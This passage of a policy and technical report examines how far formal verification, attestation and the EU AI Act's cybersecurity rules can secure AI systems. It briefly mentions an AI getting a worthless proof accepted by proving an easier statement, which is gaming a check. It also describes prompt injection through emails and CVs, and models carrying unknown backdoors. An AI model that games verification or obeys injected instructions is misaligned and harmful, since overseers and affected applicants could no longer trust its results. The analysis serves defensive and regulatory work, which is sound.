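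An AI could still get a worthless proof accepted by proving an easier statement than the one requested. To prevent this, Axiom, a company that proves properties of cryptographic software, has a separate program compare the final statement with a reference copy. The proof checker could also have a flaw. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof system, recommends independent checkers because a disagreement between two can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

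### Errors that a checker accepts

A checker can't verify that a specification matches what people want. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

Experts also make mistakes of this kind, though less obvious ones. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on three different models to examine a benchmark for writing proved software. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

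Symbolic Software (2026) describes a similar mistake in a cryptography library by the company Cryspen. The library's formal specification for ML-KEM, an encryption standard, had differed from the official text since August 2024. The proof tool had never checked this part of the code against the specification, because the developers had set it to accept the match without proof. The project's status page still listed the part as verified. Even a completed proof could only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification.

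Claude's proofs are less vulnerable to this problem because a rule against crashing is short and applies to every program in the same way. An error is more likely to be in the model of the processor and operating system, or in code outside the proof. The blog kirancodes.me describes two such errors that affected lean-zip, a compression program with proofs that decompressing a file restores the original. The code that reads ZIP headers had no proofs, and it reserved memory based on a size stated in the file without checking that size. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. Every proof about a Lean program depends on this software being correct.

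These examples support Keles's complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but does not find the label reassuring. A buyer would learn more from the exact statement that was proved and the assumptions behind it.

### Verified software with an unverified model

Developers are also applying these methods to the software that connects models to tools. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider writing such descriptions an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about a description applies only to what the description covers.

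Even a perfect proof of the toolkit would not show how the model inside it will respond to a stranger's email. The proof could show that the toolkit passes the email to the model unaltered and carries out the model's commands exactly, but the toolkit would then also pass on any injection in the email and carry out the resulting command. Proofs about neural networks don't show how the model will respond either, because they cover much smaller networks and simpler properties.

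Attestation has the same limit. If Microsoft had run Copilot on servers like Apple's, EchoLeak would still have worked, because the attack needed no change to Copilot's software and sent the data out through the employee's browser. Apple protects model files against tampering as it does code, but a correctly signed model can still contain a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about. Private Cloud Compute protects users against dishonest server staff but not against injections, which are also a risk because the new Siri uses the service for tasks that involve tools.

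### What has to be checked after an update

When Apple updates its server software, the new version has a new measurement. Phones automatically check that this measurement is in the log, but researchers have to examine the software again. They can concentrate on what changed, although a small change, such as new logging, can have wide effects. If Apple changes only the model, the phone's check still works, but earlier tests of how the model responds to injections may no longer apply.

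New hardware needs its own certificates and, on Google's servers, an entry in the ledger. Attestation can also become less trustworthy without any change to the machine, as TEE.fail showed for fully updated machines. Anyone relying on it then has to choose between rejecting attestations from the affected chips, requiring a second maker's signature as Apple does, and depending on guards at the data centre.

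A proof about compiled code applies only to that exact program, so changing a line of the library or using a newer compiler produces different instructions that need a new proof. Proofs about source code remain valid when the compiler changes, but users then have to trust the compiler. Small edits can break either kind of proof, which according to Lean was a serious obstacle for an earlier generation of automatic tools. AI makes the proofs easier to repair, and a no-crash specification can stay the same between versions. But if an update adds a function, somebody has to write a test program that calls it, or the new proofs will pass without covering it.

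## The European Union's legal duty to stay secure

Apple and Anthropic chose what to verify and when to verify it again, but European law will soon give companies less choice for some AI systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This makes something close to the Asilomar principle legally binding. Authorities can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty starts to apply in December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

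### Which systems it covers

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

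Most of the products attacked in the earlier cases would not normally count as high-risk. Copilot, ChatGPT Atlas, Cline and Drift are general tools, and a serious breach does not necessarily bring them under Article 15. Aircraft systems such as ACAS Xu fall mainly under aviation law, which has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to protect the models themselves.

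Duties under the Act depend more on a system's purpose than on its technology. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer who repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. An employer who sets up a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for its security under Article 15.

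### What the five paragraphs require

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes in full, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", but it sets no minimum score. Paragraph 5 requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a system that ranks job applicants may need stronger protection than one that schedules their interviews.

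OwnYourAI's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of a legal paper, lists "lifecycle" and "consistent" among the terms whose meaning is unclear. A lifecycle might end when the vendor stops selling a product or when the last customer stops using it. "Consistent" is even harder to apply to security, because a system that resists the same attacks equally well every year will have consistent test results even as improving attackers make its users less safe.

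Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but the Act does not prescribe a measure, so a provider doesn't have to publish attack success rates like those in Anthropic's system cards.

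Paragraph 4 concerns errors and faults that can occur without an attacker. It suggests backups and, for systems that keep learning, requires providers to limit the risk that biased outputs become training data.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, although Greshake and colleagues had described the indirect kind a year before the Act became law. Prompt injection still fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, and the list is not exhaustive. The paragraph less clearly covers an employee who misuses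 an account the company gave them, since they may be neither unauthorised nor a third party.

The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, so the Act also covers cases where prevention fails.

### Duties after the sale

Several other articles make the lifecycle requirement more concrete. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a false memory that an attacker planted in an assistant a year earlier.

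Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse information about how their systems perform after sale, and to check that the systems still comply. The Commission originally had to write a binding template for the monitoring plan, but after a 2026 amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner after a death or a major disruption of infrastructure. The Act defines these incidents by the harm they cause, which includes serious damage to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers don't have to report a successful attack under this article if it causes no such harm, even if a similar attack could cause harm later.

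The fourth duty is reassessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that changes the system's intended purpose.

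### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for systems in Annex III.

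| Systems | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The duties on monitoring and incident reporting are in a later chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But these duties apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that defines such systems is in the postponed part, so they will probably have little effect on hiring software before December 2027.

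A further exception, for systems put on the market before the relevant date, may last much longer. Unless such a system is intended for public authorities, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the provider can keep selling new copies of the old design. A private employer could therefore be using a hiring system in 2032 that has never had to meet Article 15.

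That is a strange result for a duty meant to last throughout a system's life, because an unchanged system can become easier to attack as attackers learn. It may also discourage improvements. A provider that rebuilt an old system to work like CaMeL would be significantly changing its design, and would then have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems.

### The missing technical standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can show compliance in other ways, but must then justify their own reading of words like "appropriate".

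The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* ("The European Union publishes the first harmonised standard"). The other standards, including CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, were still in development that month.

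The standard most relevant to Article 15 is a draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act's list omits. It also has clauses on when in a system's life to repeat security tests, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and what result counts as a pass. Threats related to generative AI take up about one of the dozen pages on protective measures.

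The draft also states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope, although systems still need it. EchoLeak would have been only partly in scope, because its email exploited a language model but the stolen data left through an ordinary web service. A provider that followed only this standard might thoroughly test the model against such emails without ever examining how data could leave through the web service.

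National standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026, and the German body DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the earlier round of comments ends favourably. They will deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

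### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers software and connected devices whether or not they contain AI. It sets a minimum length for the vague idea of a lifecycle by requiring manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability that they know attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act set reporting to begin on 11 September 2026 and its main requirements to apply from 11 December 2027.

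This reporting duty covers far fewer flaws than researchers find. Nobody had evidence that attackers were using the ReLeak flaws in Copilot, so Microsoft would not have had to report them as exploited, even during the weeks they remained unfixed. The rule limits how long a company can keep quiet about real attacks, but only if the company notices them, which was difficult in several of the Copilot cases.

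The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a general standard, published on 18 November 2026, that covers a product from design to withdrawal. The products covered include operating systems, browsers and password managers, as well as cloud services that support a product's functions. The Act would generally not cover a hiring assistant that employers reach only through a website, but it could cover one that comes with a desktop program.

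Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Act itself states that a high-risk AI product meeting certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This saves manufacturers some paperwork, but it doesn't settle how much security is enough, because one of the conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires.

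### A hiring assistant gets a new model

Suppose in January 2028 a software vendor starts selling an assistant that reads job applications and ranks candidates. The assistant uses another company's language model, which the vendor replaces with a newer one in January 2029. The vendor is the provider, and each employer that uses the assistant is a deployer.

| Who | What they must do about the change |
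|---|---|
| Model supplier | Give the vendor the information, technical access and help promised in their written agreement |
| Vendor | Decide whether the change is a substantial modification, make sure the system still complies, and update its documentation and instructions |
| Employer | Follow the new instructions, supervise and monitor the assistant, and keep its logs |
| Authority | Investigate if there is reason to, though it does not approve the change beforehand |

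The vendor has the hardest decision. It could argue that its original assessment planned for new models, or that the replacement does not affect compliance. The second argument would need test results, because a newer model can resist most attacks better but one attack worse, as Opus 5.5 did with pasted text. The new model might obey an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV that the old one would have ignored. The vendor should repeat its earlier attacks, try new ones designed for the new model, and check that its filters still work with that model. If the new model can also call tools, the vendor has to examine what an applicant's text could make it do.

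If the change is substantial, the vendor must carry out a new conformity assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. For hiring software, the vendor's own staff compare the system with the requirements, and the vendor signs a declaration.

The vendor depends on its supplier for some of the evidence. The amended Act requires a written agreement between them and allows fines for breaking this rule. A useful agreement would require the supplier to share the results of its injection tests and to give advance notice of any new version of the model, since a supplier that hosts a model can replace it without any change to the vendor's own software.

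The employer doesn't have to repeat the vendor's security tests. But if it makes a substantial modification, for instance by connecting the assistant to a model of its own choice, it becomes the provider and needs its own conformity assessment. The original vendor must then help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing.

If the vendor had instead launched the assistant in January 2027 and replaced the model in January 2028, the first version would never have had to meet Article 15. The replacement could well count as a significant change in design, and the vendor would then face its first conformity assessment rather than its second.

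### Approval in advance, and advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a manufacturer's plan for some changes to an AI model before the manufacturer makes them. It first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr.

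The AI Act's exception for planned changes is similar, but the hiring vendor would assess its own plan, while the FDA reviews the manufacturer's. The FDA's approach works best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change, for example that it will retrain a model on more scans of the same kind. It suits the hiring assistant less well, because nobody can describe in advance the language model that another company will release next year. A plan could still name the tests that any new model must pass, but someone would have to keep adding new attacks to them, or a model could pass by resisting only old ones.

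For AI agents in general, the US government has mostly relied on advice. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend denying agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, using several layers of defence, and monitoring and reassessing agents continuously. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such systems could be insecure even when each agent was protected individually.

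The guidance is voluntary and carries no penalty for organisations that ignore it. But organisations could use it immediately, and it applies to the kinds of agents that attackers have hijacked, most of which Article 15 does not cover.

### How much an assessor could verify

One objection to Article 15 is that it requires security nobody can demonstrate. High-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attackers, yet OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. A vendor that builds a hiring assistant on a language model must sign a declaration that the system complies, and it could not honestly do so if resilience means that no applicant can manipulate the ranking.

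The Act can be read as requiring a sound process. Security must be appropriate to the risks, and the measures include detecting and recovering from attacks as well as preventing them. The draft standard supports this reading, since it accepts that providers cannot remove every risk. Similarly, a hospital can have a duty to control infections without having to guarantee that no patient catches one.

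The reply is right about the law, but it makes compliance weaker evidence of security.

A company can follow a process carefully and still have a weak product. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A yes does not show how hard the testers tried. Cline advertised compliance with a security standard while Khan's warnings went unanswered, and Salesloft had passed its customers' questionnaires.

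A competent assessor could still verify a good deal about the hiring assistant. They could confirm that the logs work, that the vendor tested the version now in use, and that it repeated the tests after changing the model. They could inspect which tools the model can call, and show fairly conclusively that text in a CV cannot cause the assistant to send an email or open another candidate's file. They could also rerun the vendor's attacks and add some of their own, to measure how often those attacks succeed against that version.

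They could not rule out that an applicant will find wording that raises their score. Restricting the model's tools doesn't prevent this, because the score is the model's own judgement of the applicant's text. A recruiter who reads the highest-ranked applications may notice a poor candidate near the top, but is unlikely to notice a good one whom the manipulated ranking pushed down.

For hiring software, this assessor will usually work for the vendor. An outsider will check the software only if an authority investigates or a customer insists, so the final wording of the cybersecurity standard matters a great deal. If the standard requires new test attacks after every change of model, with a stated level of attacker knowledge and a pass mark, an authority could easily identify a vendor that had skipped them. If vendors can set their own pass marks, the authority may be able to check only that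 they recorded their reasons for choosing them.
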